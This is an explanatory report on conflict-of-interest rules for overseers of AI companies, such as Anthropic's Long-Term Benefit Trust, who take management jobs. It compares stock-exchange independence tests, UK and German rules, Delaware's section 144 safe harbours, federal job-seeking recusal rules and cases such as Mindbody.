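# Conflict-of-interest rules when members of AI lab oversight bodies take jobs in company management

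## AI mission oversight bodies and why a move into management matters

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had stepped down from the Long-Term Benefit Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

The Trust is an example of a mission oversight body, meaning a trust, nonprofit board or committee charged with holding a company to a stated public purpose. Members of these bodies may be called trustees, directors or committee members, and "overseer" here covers all of them. Management means the chief executive and other senior officers who run the company as its employees. Overseers are useful to the public only to the extent that they will oppose management when the mission requires it, and someone who hopes to work for management has a reason to hold back.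 How much that matters depends on what a company's overseers control, which depends first on the company's legal form.

### The legal forms

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is one, under Delaware law. Its directors weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its sale of shares to the public, describes this balancing as a requirement. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described the balancing as something the law permits, and it conceded that the corporate form alone does not make directors accountable to anyone besides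 stockholders.

Anthropic added a purpose trust to fill that gap. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees fail them. Trustees of a purpose trust serve a goal instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust's purpose mirrors the company's own and that the trustees must use their powers to serve it. Because the Trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, someone else needs the right to enforce it. The agreement they describe gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. This is awkward for handling conflicts of interest, because if a trustee was lenient with management, the parties with a clear right to complain would be the company that management runs and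 the investors who profit from it.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company, usually through the power to appoint the company's directors. A charity has no owners, so its board must serve the charitable purpose and, in the United States, answers to the state attorney general, who polices charitable assets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, and the business below it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies therefore combine a public benefit corporation with a second body that chooses directors.

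### What overseers decide

In the ordinary company that Anthropic described in 2023 as its starting point, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. The directors select and oversee the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage the staff. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, which gives them another reason to care about the share price. A mission oversight body takes over the stockholders' role in choosing directors for some or all of the board seats, but the directors still oversee the company's leaders, who still manage the staff.

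An overseer who worries that testing of a new model is rushed can help choose a director who shares the worry, but cannot order an engineer to slow down. The director has one vote among several on who should be chief executive and what the chief executive must do. The chief executive then decides who runs the testing and with what budget. The overseer's influence therefore depends on the judgement of several other people, and may take months to have any effect.

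Anthropic's Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter's account of the final prospectus. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. A single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of that vote, however many shares the public buys, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two of those founders are the chief executive and the president. Outside investors therefore cannot change the board if they come to distrust management, and the trustees are the only electors the founders cannot simply outvote. This makes a trustee's independence from management matter more than it would in a company with ordinary shareholder voting. However, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, according to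 Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close study of the filing.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the company's charter shortly before the share sale, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Trustees can request information from the company, though Morley and colleagues note that it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Trustees also advise the leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Some bodies go further and review safety work themselves, as OpenAI's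 safety and security committee was set up to do.

Overseers do not control much of a company's business. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust's special class of stock gives it no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Overseers do not hire staff, set prices or sign contracts. Public accounts are less clear on whether they can block a particular decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic's own summaries mention powers to elect and remove directors and a right to notice, but no veto. The most likely explanation, suggested by loops, is that advance notice gives the Trust time to act through the directors it has elected.

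The power to remove people can also fail when it is used. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. An overseer who remembers that week will treat removal as a last resort. Most oversight then consists of asking questions, giving advice and choosing the next director, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an overseer asked the hard questions.

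### Directions of movement

People cross between oversight and other work in several ways, and the worry differs with the direction.

A manager may become an overseer. For example, a retired chief executive who joins the trust that oversees their old company will judge their own past decisions and their former colleagues. This tie is in the past, so anyone can find it on a CV, and a rule can block the appointment before it takes effect.

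An overseer may leave for a rival company or for government. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first members, left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The main danger when an overseer joins a rival is that he or she will share confidential plans, and when an overseer joins government, that he or she will favour, or seem to favour, the company he or she used to advise. The company under oversight doesn't pay the overseer's next salary in either case, so the overseer has little to gain by pleasing its management.

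A move from overseeing a company into its management differs from other conflicts of interest because the tie is still in the future while the overseer is in office. On the day of a vote, an overseer may own no shares and have no past employment or relatives at the company, yet still hope for a job there. When Anthropic (2026) announced that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined the Trust, it described trustees as independent of its management and investors and noted that they hold no equity. A ban on equity removes one financial interest but does not address the prospect of a salary.

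### How the move can do harm

Harm can begin well before an overseer changes jobs. An overseer who hopes to work for the company has a reason to accept management's account of a problem, favor director candidates the chief executive will be comfortable with, and let notice of a large transaction pass without comment. This can happen without a job offer, a bargain, or even a conscious choice. Meeting minutes will rarely reveal it, because leniency consists mostly of things an overseer did not do. The date when job talks began is therefore one of the most useful facts an outsider could have, and Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment does not include it.

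An overseer's move into management may also affect the colleagues who remain. Once one member becomes an executive, the others know that the company hires from their ranks. Even if the appointment was entirely proper, this can change what they expect to gain from good relations with management.

An overseer who joins the company's management also brings knowledge of the oversight body itself: which directors it has doubts about, which trustees disagree, and what it would take for them to remove somebody. Management can use this knowledge to judge how far it may go. The company's own secrets are not at risk, as they would be if the overseer joined a rival. Personal loyalty also complicates oversight, because the remaining overseers must now assess a friend's work. Cuéllar's new post reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs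 chief to tackle AI policy*. Amodei also chairs the board whose majority the Trust elects.

A trustee who moves into management also leaves a seat empty. When Anthropic named the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs to the Trust in October 2026, Kahn reported that two of its five seats had been open, one of them since Cuéllar's departure in August. With three trustees in office, two make a majority. Zinner noted that one seat was still vacant when the company filed its final prospectus, and the share sale closed on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust was short of members while the company rewrote its charter and rearranged its voting shares, when full membership would have been most useful. It also lost Cuéllar's experience as co-lead of California's Frontier AI Working Group to the company it oversees.

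A shortage of trustees can delay appointments to the company's board. A director whom the Trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. The Trust's choices had lost their majority and now made up three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. Cuéllar's departure came three months after the resignation and did not cause the vacancy, but the example shows how a delay in filling seats can shift control of the board toward management.

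Management can also influence who replaces a departing overseer. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, but Morley and colleagues describe a duty to consult the company's directors and chief executive first, and under the 2026 terms that Zinner reports, a board committee receives advance notice. A company that hires one of its overseers therefore creates a vacancy and then comments on the candidates to fill it. In principle, it could remove a troublesome overseer by offering them an attractive job. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and a sound rule would not require proof of such a motive.

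There are reasons to let overseers move into management. A former overseer knows the mission and can argue for it where decisions start, months before a trustee would hear of them. People suited to overseeing an AI company are often the people it would want to employ, and trustees who serve one-year terms might decline to serve if doing so closed off later work. The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter make a more general argument in a paper covered by Fortune. They warn that guardians of a mission may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this a "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its parent company. If they are right, some closeness between overseers and managers could be healthy, but this is a reason to want overseers who understand the business, not ones who hope for a job in it.

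Company law, audit, regulation and charity law offer three main tools:

- An independence test is a rule that lists the ties which disqualify a person from counting as independent of management.
- Recusal means staying out of the discussion and the vote on a matter in which one has a conflict.
- A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between leaving an oversight role and starting a job with the organisation one oversaw.

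Conflict-of-interest rules apply at different times. An independence test applies when an overseer joins the body and at later reviews, while recusal applies once a particular conflict is known. A cooling-off period delays the reward of a management job and gives inside knowledge time to become outdated before the overseer can use it. Separate succession rules cover filling the vacant seat.

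## What counts as independence, and why most tests look backwards

Nobody can check directly whether a director would stand up to the chief executive, so independence tests rely on facts that people can verify, such as past jobs, payments and family ties. Stock exchanges wrote the most detailed tests, which apply to directors of listed companies. These tests do not cover trustees who sit outside the company's board, as the members of Anthropic's Trust do. Anyone drafting rules for a mission oversight body would still probably start from them and inherit their gaps.

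### The American tests

The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under Rule 303A.02 of the NYSE manual, a director qualifies as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company, directly or through another organisation. The exchange tells boards to consider all relevant facts, including commercial, legal, charitable and family ties. Even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

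Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks of them. A director is not independent if he or she:

- is an employee of the company, or was one within the last three years;
- received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve-month period within the last three years, not counting fees for board service or a pension for earlier work;
- works for the company's audit firm, or worked on the company's audit there within the last three years;
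- was, within the last three years, an executive of another company while one of this company's present executives sat on its pay committee;
- works for a business whose payments to or from the company, in any of the last three fiscal years, exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

Similar limits cover close relatives.

Nasdaq's Rule 5605 uses the same three-year look-back period and $120,000 pay threshold. The exchanges differ on directors who serve as interim executives. Under NYSE rules, serving as interim chief executive or in another interim executive post does not disqualify a director from being independent once the service ends, and boards need not count the pay for it. NYSE sets no time limit on interim service, but Nasdaq exempts only service of a year or less.

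Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor, face a further test. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted it as Rule 10A-3, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The rule, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, bars committee members from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company apart from pay for board work. There is no $120,000 allowance. Fees to a member's spouse or to a law firm in which the member is a partner also count. Members also may not be affiliates of the company, which broadly means people who control it or whom it controls.

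Rule 10A-3 is strict about money, but it has no look-back period. It covers what a member accepts while on the committee. The three-year look-back comes from the exchange's own independence test, which NYSE audit committee members must also pass. Nasdaq adds that a member must not have helped prepare the company's financial statements in the past three years.

### The British and German rules

The UK Corporate Governance Code of 2024 looks further back but is less strict. Its provision 10, as reproduced in White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024), lists circumstances that are likely to impair a non-executive director's independence or could appear to. They include employment by the company within the last five years, a material business relationship within the last three, any pay beyond a director's fee, and more than nine years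 on the board. Under provision 9, the chair should be independent on appointment. A chief executive should not go on to chair the same company, and a board that wants an exception should consult major shareholders first and publish its reasons.

A company may depart from one of these provisions if it gives a cogent and transparent explanation of how it still meets the principle behind it, according to the *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) from the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the Code. A board can therefore classify someone who was the company's finance chief last year as independent if it explains why.

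German law is closer to the situation of a mission oversight body. A stock corporation's management board runs the business, while a separate supervisory board oversees the managers and may not take over their work. Section 100 of the Stock Corporation Act (juris English translation) bars anyone who sat on a listed company's management board in the past two years from joining its supervisory board, unless stockholders with more than 25% of the votes nominate them. This is stricter than the American tests, which let a former executive join the board at once but don't count him or her as "independent".

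Section 105 forbids sitting on both boards at the same time. It also contains the only provision in this group written for an overseer who moves into management. The supervisory board may appoint one of its members to stand in for a missing or incapacitated manager, for a period fixed in advance and of at most one year in total. The member may not do supervisory work during that time. Neither section imposes a waiting period on a member who resigns and takes a permanent management post.

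The same statute also requires a court to fill vacancies on a supervisory board that has been short of members for more than three months, if the management board, a supervisory board member or a stockholder petitions for it. Under a similar rule, a court could have filled the seat on Anthropic's board that was empty for months in 2026.

### The asymmetry

Most of these rules make a director wait two to five years before moving from management to oversight, but they require no wait for a move from oversight to management.

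| Rule | Executive who becomes an overseer | Overseer who becomes an executive |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE 303A.02 | Not independent for three years, unless the post was interim | Stops counting as independent on becoming an employee |
| Nasdaq 5605 | Not independent for three years, unless the post was interim and lasted a year or less | Stops counting as independent on becoming an employee |
| SEC Rule 10A-3 | May join the audit committee once company fees stop, if the exchange's test allows | Must leave the audit committee |
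| UK Code, provisions 9 and 10 | Independence in doubt for five years; a chief executive should not become chair | Stops counting as independent |
| German Act, sections 100 and 105 | Barred from a listed company's supervisory board for two years, with an exception for nominees of large stockholders | Must give up the supervisory seat, unless standing in for a year or less |

The timing of the American rules partly explains why they look backwards. Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after their boards had failed to stop false accounting, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response. NYSE rewrote its own standards in the same period. In a 2003 notice published by the SEC, the exchange said it aimed to help restore investor confidence and ensure the independence of directors. The list of disqualifying ties fits one kind of bad board, where retired managers, the company's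 lawyers and its paid consultants vote on the chief executive's proposals.

A director who becomes an executive does not create that kind of board. He or she is now openly a manager, and the company has to find its independent majority among the other directors. The tests were designed to assess who sits on the board today, not whether earlier votes were honest.

Tests also look backwards for practical reasons. A company can check a director's past jobs and pay with an annual questionnaire, but it cannot check whether the director hopes for a job in management. Long waits also leave fewer people to choose from who know the business. NYSE proposed a five-year look-back before settling on three, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*. When a chief executive dies or resigns, a board sometimes needs a director to take over within days,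 which a compulsory wait would prevent. The interim exceptions and the German stand-in rule both allow for this.

The main gap in NYSE's list is prospective employment. Nothing on the list applies to a director who is still discussing a job with the chief executive. NYSE concedes that no list can anticipate every conflict, so it also has boards consider whether a director has a material relationship with the company. That broader question could cover the job talks. But the board can consider the talks only if somebody has disclosed them, and the people judging them are the director's colleagues.

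Those colleagues often make the appointment as well. The UK Code gives non-executive directors a prime role in appointing and removing executives, so when a company hires one of its own non-executives into management, the people best placed to object are the candidate's fellow non-executives. The Code asks a non-executive who resigns with unresolved concerns about the company to put them in a written statement to the chair, but a director who is leaving the board to join management is unlikely to write one.

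The gap looks odd compared with the rules for auditors. In the US, an audit firm must give up a client if the client's new finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year, but the audit committee member who supervised the firm can take the same job immediately.

### Delaware's case-by-case approach

Delaware, where Anthropic and a large share of American public companies are incorporated, long left it mostly to judges to decide whether a director was independent. A stock exchange's test classifies a director once for all purposes, while a Delaware court considers one director and one decision and asks who stood to gain from it.

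The court first presumes that the directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. A stockholder can rebut this presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved a deal either had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The company must then meet the "entire fairness" standard, which essentially means persuading a judge that both the price and the process were fair.

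*In re Oracle* (2003) shows how far such an inquiry can reach. Stockholders accused several Oracle directors and executives, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of selling shares on inside information. Oracle let a committee of two directors decide whether to pursue the claims. Both were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the share sales, and they recommended dropping the case. Neither had worked for Oracle or depended on it for a living, so they would have largely passed a test based on jobs and pay. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine nevertheless refused to end the lawsuit, because of the defendants' ties to Stanford. One was a professor there who had taught one of the committee members, another was an alumnus and donor, and Ellison had given to the university and had considered giving much more.

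The committee had to prove its own independence in that case, a heavier burden than directors usually carry, so the result does not mean that a shared university always disqualifies someone. Ellison's possible gifts are the part of the case most relevant to prospective employment, because Stanford had not received the money and might never have. A judge could consider that possible future benefit, which a look-back period would miss.

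The drawback of this approach is that it applies only after somebody has found out about the relationship and sued. Companies also disliked being unable to predict how a court would rule. In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law through Senate Bill 21. Many observers saw the amendment as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of reincorporating elsewhere after recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

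The amended section creates safe harbours, meaning procedures that shield a conflicted deal from damages and court orders. Under the Delaware Code, a deal between a company and one of its directors qualifies if a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. Those facts include the director's part in starting or negotiating the deal. A deal also qualifies if disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed vote, or if it is proven fair.

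A contract that makes a sitting director an executive is a deal of this kind. Delaware law therefore gives a board good reason to record how the job came about. But the protection covers only the contract, not the director's votes on other matters during the talks.

The statute's definitions could cover a job that a director was only hoping for at the time of those earlier votes. A director is disinterested only if he or she has no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who has one. A material interest can be an "actual or potential benefit", and a relationship can be one of employment, so long as it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

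However, the amendments also require courts to give weight to the exchange tests, which were designed to describe the make-up of a board. If the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence, the court must presume that he or she is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome the presumption. Consider a director who wants to become finance chief and votes to let the company buy a property from the chief executive. The director has never worked for the company and passes the exchange test, so the court starts by presuming that he or she is disinterested. A stockholder would need specific evidence of the job talks to overcome that presumption, and private conversations leave little.

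Another clause affects overseers who help to choose directors. If someone with a material interest in a deal nominated or voted for a director, that alone is not evidence that the director has a conflict of interest. So when an overseer becomes an executive and wants a deal with the company, the directors whom the overseer helped to elect can still approve it as disinterested directors, unless there is other evidence of a conflict.

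The courts have so far left the amendments intact. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, decided on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected two objections, which Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* describes. The challengers argued that the safe harbours took away the power of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to grant fair remedies, and that the law wiped out claims that had already arisen. Because of the ruling, the amendments also apply to some conduct from before 2025.

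An early decision on a share grant, *Ayers*, gives some idea of how judges will treat pay for insiders. According to *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the process behind the grant weakened the claim of bad faith. The pay committee had relied on an outside consultant, negotiated the award downward and made its approval depend on a separate review by another committee. Directors who set their own pay must still prove fairness unless disinterested stockholders approve the pay. A board that wanted to hire one of its own members could follow the *Ayers* steps fairly cheaply, and they would at least produce a record for outsiders to examine.

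### What a controlled company may skip

The NYSE treats a company as controlled when one person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. It does not require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay. The threshold is relevant to Anthropic because its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

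A controlled company still needs an audit committee of at least three members, all of whom must pass both the exchange's independence test and Rule 10A-3. It must also disclose that it is using the exemption. If it stops being a controlled company, it has a year to appoint a majority of independent directors.

The usual case for the exemption does not carry over to a public mission. It holds that independent directors protect scattered shareholders from managers, whereas an owner with most of the votes can protect itself by replacing the board. But when the controlling holders are also the managers, the exemption lifts the requirement for independent directors at the companies where outsiders have the least power to remove anyone. Under the exemption, a director who becomes an executive can stay on the board and even join the committee that sets executive pay, and the company does not have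 to appoint an independent replacement.

NYSE also doesn't require a listed company's independent nominating committee to select directors whom a third party has a legal right to nominate. If a mission oversight trust held such a right, its candidates would get no independent review except the trust's own, so the trustees' own independence would matter more.

### An audit committee member becomes finance chief

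A hypothetical NYSE-listed company has no controlling shareholder and seven directors. Four of the directors are independent, and three of those four make up the audit committee. In November the chief executive asks one of the three whether she would consider becoming finance chief. In February the committee reviews the annual accounts. The director signs a contract in April and starts work on June 1.

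The risk is greatest in February. Rule 10A-3 makes the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. If the auditor objects to how the finance department recorded a large sale, the director helps decide between the auditor and the department she may soon run. She still passes every item on NYSE's list, because she has received nothing from the company except her director's fee.

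After April, a board would find it hard to say that she had no material relationship with the company, and a careful board would take her off the committee at once. The fixed rules do not disqualify her until June 1, when she becomes an employee. Employment ends her independence under the exchange's test, and her salary is a fee that Rule 10A-3 forbids.

The committee now has two members, one below the minimum. SEC rules allow exchanges to let a member who has lost independence stay on until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first, but only if the cause was outside the member's reasonable control. A merger that made her outside employer an affiliate of the company might qualify. She chose to accept the job, so she cannot use this cure period and has to leave the committee.

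The company must promptly tell the exchange about any material breach of the audit committee rules, and it gets a chance to fix the breach before the exchange can delist its shares. Nasdaq gives a company with a single vacancy on the audit committee until its next annual meeting or one year from the vacancy, whichever is sooner, but always at least 180 days. Finding a replacement may take a while, because NYSE requires at least one committee member to have accounting or financial management expertise, and a woman qualified to run the finance department was quite likely that member.

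The full board also loses its independent majority if she stays on as a director, since only three of the seven directors are then independent. Adding one independent director makes four of eight, which is still not a majority, so the company needs to add two. If she gives up her seat, one independent replacement restores the majority, with four of seven. The rules therefore give the company a mild reason to take her off the board, but no reason to delay hiring her.

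Suppose she leaves the finance job after four years and returns to the board as an ordinary director. She can join immediately, but she does not count as independent, and cannot rejoin the audit committee, until three years after her employment ended. Under the UK Code, her independence would be in question for five years, or longer if more than nine years had passed since she first joined the board. If she had sat on the management board of a listed German company, she could not join its supervisory board for two years unless large stockholders nominated her.

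If the company had instead called her its interim finance chief, NYSE's exception would let the board find her independent as soon as she stepped down, however long she had served. Rule 10A-3 would not bar her once her salary had stopped, so she could return to the audit committee and review accounts she had prepared. At a Nasdaq company, a separate ban on members who recently worked on the financial statements would keep her off the committee for three years.

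## When the prospect of a job becomes a conflict, and what recusal can do

In the example of the audit committee member, the chief executive raised the finance job in November, but the fixed rules did not disqualify her until June. A better rule would apply sooner, and whoever writes it has to decide whether the conflict begins when she first hopes for the job, when somebody approaches her, when she first talks about it, when she receives an offer or when she accepts. An early starting point covers more of the votes that the prospect might sway, but a private hope is very hard to prove. A contract makes acceptance easy to prove, but most of the harm may have happened by then.

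### The US federal rules

The US government probably has the most detailed rules on this, because its officials regularly regulate, audit and buy from organisations that might hire them. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law that covers executive branch employees and, as Counsel Stack's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* shows, directors of the regional Federal Reserve banks. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter if they know that certain others have a financial interest in it, including a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the official "is negotiating or has any arrangement concerning prospective employment", in the words of OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*. The law therefore treats a future employer's financial interest much like the official's own. Under the first exception in subsection (b), as given in vLex's *18 U.S.C.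 § 208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*, the government can waive the ban, but only after the official discloses the interest.

The statute does not cover a job search that has not yet reached negotiation. Ethics regulations, in subpart F of 5 CFR part 2635, extend the duty to stay out of a matter to earlier stages, on the ground that an official who is only looking for a job may already be less than impartial. eCFR's *§ 2635.603 Definitions* lists three ways in which an employee begins "seeking employment":

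- negotiating with a possible employer;
- contacting a possible employer about a job without being asked, unless the only purpose is to request an application form;
- answering someone else's approach with anything other than a rejection.

Negotiating means a two-way discussion aimed at reaching an agreement about possible employment, even if it doesn't concern a specific post or its terms. The US Department of Agriculture's *Seeking Other Employment* defines it more broadly for the department's staff, as any discussion with a prospective employer about a possible future job.

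One of the regulation's examples shows how early these definitions apply. A government auditor is checking a contractor's overhead accounts when the contractor's head of accounting mentions a possible vacancy and asks whether the auditor might be interested. The auditor asks what the work would involve. That question counts as seeking employment, but not yet as negotiating. The two then meet to discuss the duties and how the auditor could gain a missing qualification. That meeting counts as negotiating, even though neither mentions salary.

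The regulation defines employment to include a consulting contract or an unpaid seat on a board, so an official can't avoid the rule by starting as an adviser. The rule also applies to officials who use a headhunter. They count as seeking employment once the headhunter has passed on their CV and told them which organisation received it.

An official stops seeking employment when either side rejects the possibility and all discussions have ended. If the official sent an unsolicited CV and received no sign of interest, the search ends after two months. Postponing discussions does not end the search. The table sets out what an official must do at each stage if his or her work would directly and predictably affect the possible employer's finances.

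| Stage | What a federal official must do |
|---|---|
| Private hope, or a CV posted online for anyone to see | Nothing |
| An approach or offer the official has not answered | Nothing |
| An unsolicited CV sent to one employer | Stay out of matters that involve specific parties, such as an inspection of that employer; may still work on general rules until the employer shows interest |
| Any reply to an approach except a rejection | Stay out of matters affecting the employer |
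| Negotiation | Stay out, now under criminal law as well; senior officials must also give written notice |
| Acceptance | As for negotiation, until the official leaves |
| Talks end without a job | Return to work on the matter, unless the agency extends the recusal |

The rules apply only once an official says or does something, whatever she privately hopes. A reply has a date and usually leaves a trace, so an ethics officer can check it. The drawback of this approach is clearest in the examples about polite refusals. A health official tells an admirer in a state government that she is happy in her job but will remember the interest if she ever decides to leave. This counts as a rejection, so she has no duty to act. If she had said that she could not talk until she finished a project affecting the state's funding, she would have been seeking employment from that moment. A political appointee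 who tells a law firm "I am not talking to anyone about employment until I leave the Government" has also made a valid rejection, even with only three months left in office.

Those distinctions are workable for a large civil service, where the official may never deal with that employer again, but they are less convincing for a trustee who oversees a single company. A trustee who tells the chief executive "not while I'm on the trust" has rejected the approach by the federal standard, but both now know that a job may be available later, and the trustee will keep judging the chief executive's work at every meeting.

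Under federal law, the duty to recuse begins before the duty to give notice. Most employees who are seeking work need not tell anyone unless they must do so to be taken off a matter. Section 17 of the 2012 STOCK Act sets a stricter rule for "public filers", the mostly senior officials who must publish their finances. Within three business days of starting negotiations or agreeing on a job, they must file a written statement naming the other party. They must also file a notice of recusal whenever there is a conflict of interest or the appearance of one, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. Public filers who expect negotiations to begin may file both documents early, according to the site's copy of the notice rules.

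A similar deadline for overseers would put the start of job talks on record, so outsiders could see which decisions came afterwards. However, the federal deadline runs only from the start of negotiations. Under the federal rules, an overseer who had asked "what would the work involve?" would have to step back from the company's affairs, but could keep the reason from colleagues as long as the talks went no further. On a body of five people, the overseer could hardly keep it private, because the others would notice and ask why. A small body therefore has good reason to require notice from the first reply.

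A conflict may also outlast the job talks, because a rejected candidate may resent the firm or still hope that it will reconsider. An agency can keep an employee off a matter after a job search has failed if reasonable people might question the integrity of the agency's decisions and that concern outweighs the need for the employee's work. CustomsMobile's text of the rule gives the example of an SEC employee who had left an investigation of a broker while seeking a job at the broker's law firm.

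### Executives who hid their prospects from the board

Delaware's courts usually see a case after the deal is done, and ask whether an executive's personal prospects were significant enough that the board should have known about them. In two of the leading cases, chief executives negotiated a merger or sale while thinking about their own next job.

*City of Fort Myers v. Haley* concerned John Haley, chief executive and chairman of the consulting firm Towers Watson, who led its negotiations for an $18 billion merger with Willis Group. After the announcement, Towers's share price fell, and advisers to institutional investors recommended voting against the deal. Around this time, ValueAct, an investment firm that owned shares in Willis, showed Haley a proposal for his pay at the merged company that could have given him five times what he was earning. Haley did not tell the Towers board. He then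 renegotiated the merger terms, won a larger special dividend for Towers's stockholders and got the deal approved. He became chief executive of the merged company, with a chance to earn long-term equity similar to what ValueAct had proposed, according to Justia's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*.

Stockholders claimed that Haley had breached his duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that a reasonable board member would not have considered the proposal significant when weighing the merger. In June 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back, holding that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the proposal was material to the board. The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not establish that Haley had breached his duty.

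Haley had a proposal for that pay from one investor on the other side, but no offer from the merged company, which did not yet exist. Even so, the court thought the board might have needed to know about the proposal while Haley was negotiating for his company. A board that knew could have sent someone else to renegotiate, or had another director check the terms. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the case that directors should question negotiators about their conflicts and not count on them to volunteer the information.

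The Mindbody litigation went to trial, so its facts are much better established. Mindbody sold software to gyms and spas. Its founder and chief executive, Richard Stollmeyer, had nearly all his wealth in its shares and wanted cash. In September 2018 he told Vista, a private equity firm, that he wanted a "good home" for the company and expected to stay on as chief executive for another two or three years. In October he attended a Vista conference where a speaker noted that executives at Vista's companies had earned $488.6 million since 2017. He called the presentations "mind blowing". Stollmeyer later told his financial adviser that after a sale to Vista he could make as much money in three years as he had the first time.

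The board had not authorised Stollmeyer to look for a buyer. When Vista expressed interest on October 15, he took eight days to inform all the directors. A board committee then wrote guidelines limiting what managers could tell bidders, but he ignored them and tipped off Vista that a formal sale was about to begin. Other bidders started weeks behind, and Vista bought the company for $36.50 a share. Stollmeyer began negotiating the terms of his new employment two days after the merger closed in February 2019.

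In the trial court's decision, *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation*, McCormick (2023) found that Stollmeyer had steered the sale toward Vista for personal reasons and that Vista would have paid $37.50 per share in a fair process. She ordered him to pay the shortfall of $1 per share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this result on appeal, in an opinion by Valihura (2024), also titled *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation*. The court agreed that Stollmeyer's need for cash, his wish to sell fast and his expectation of a well-rewarded job under Vista together left him unable to run the sale fairly. Because the expected job was only one part of his conflict, the case doesn't show that it would have been enough alone.

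The directors could not manage a conflict that Stollmeyer had not disclosed to them, and the trial court found that they had been "in the dark". His silence also removed his best defence. Mindbody's stockholders had approved the sale, but such a vote protects an executive only if it is informed, and they did not know the full extent of his dealings with Vista.

*Mindbody* covers earlier conduct than the federal criminal statute probably would, since the formal job talks came after the sale. The court could treat an expectation as part of a conflict because it had Stollmeyer's texts, his podcast interview and the buyer's notes. The trial record contained 1,865 joint exhibits and testimony from eighteen fact witnesses, and the final ruling came nearly six years after the sale. So a private hope can be proved, but doing so costs far more than a trust or charity could spend on checking one of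 its members. The federal test starts at the first reply, so it misses some earlier conflicts, but people can apply it at the time.

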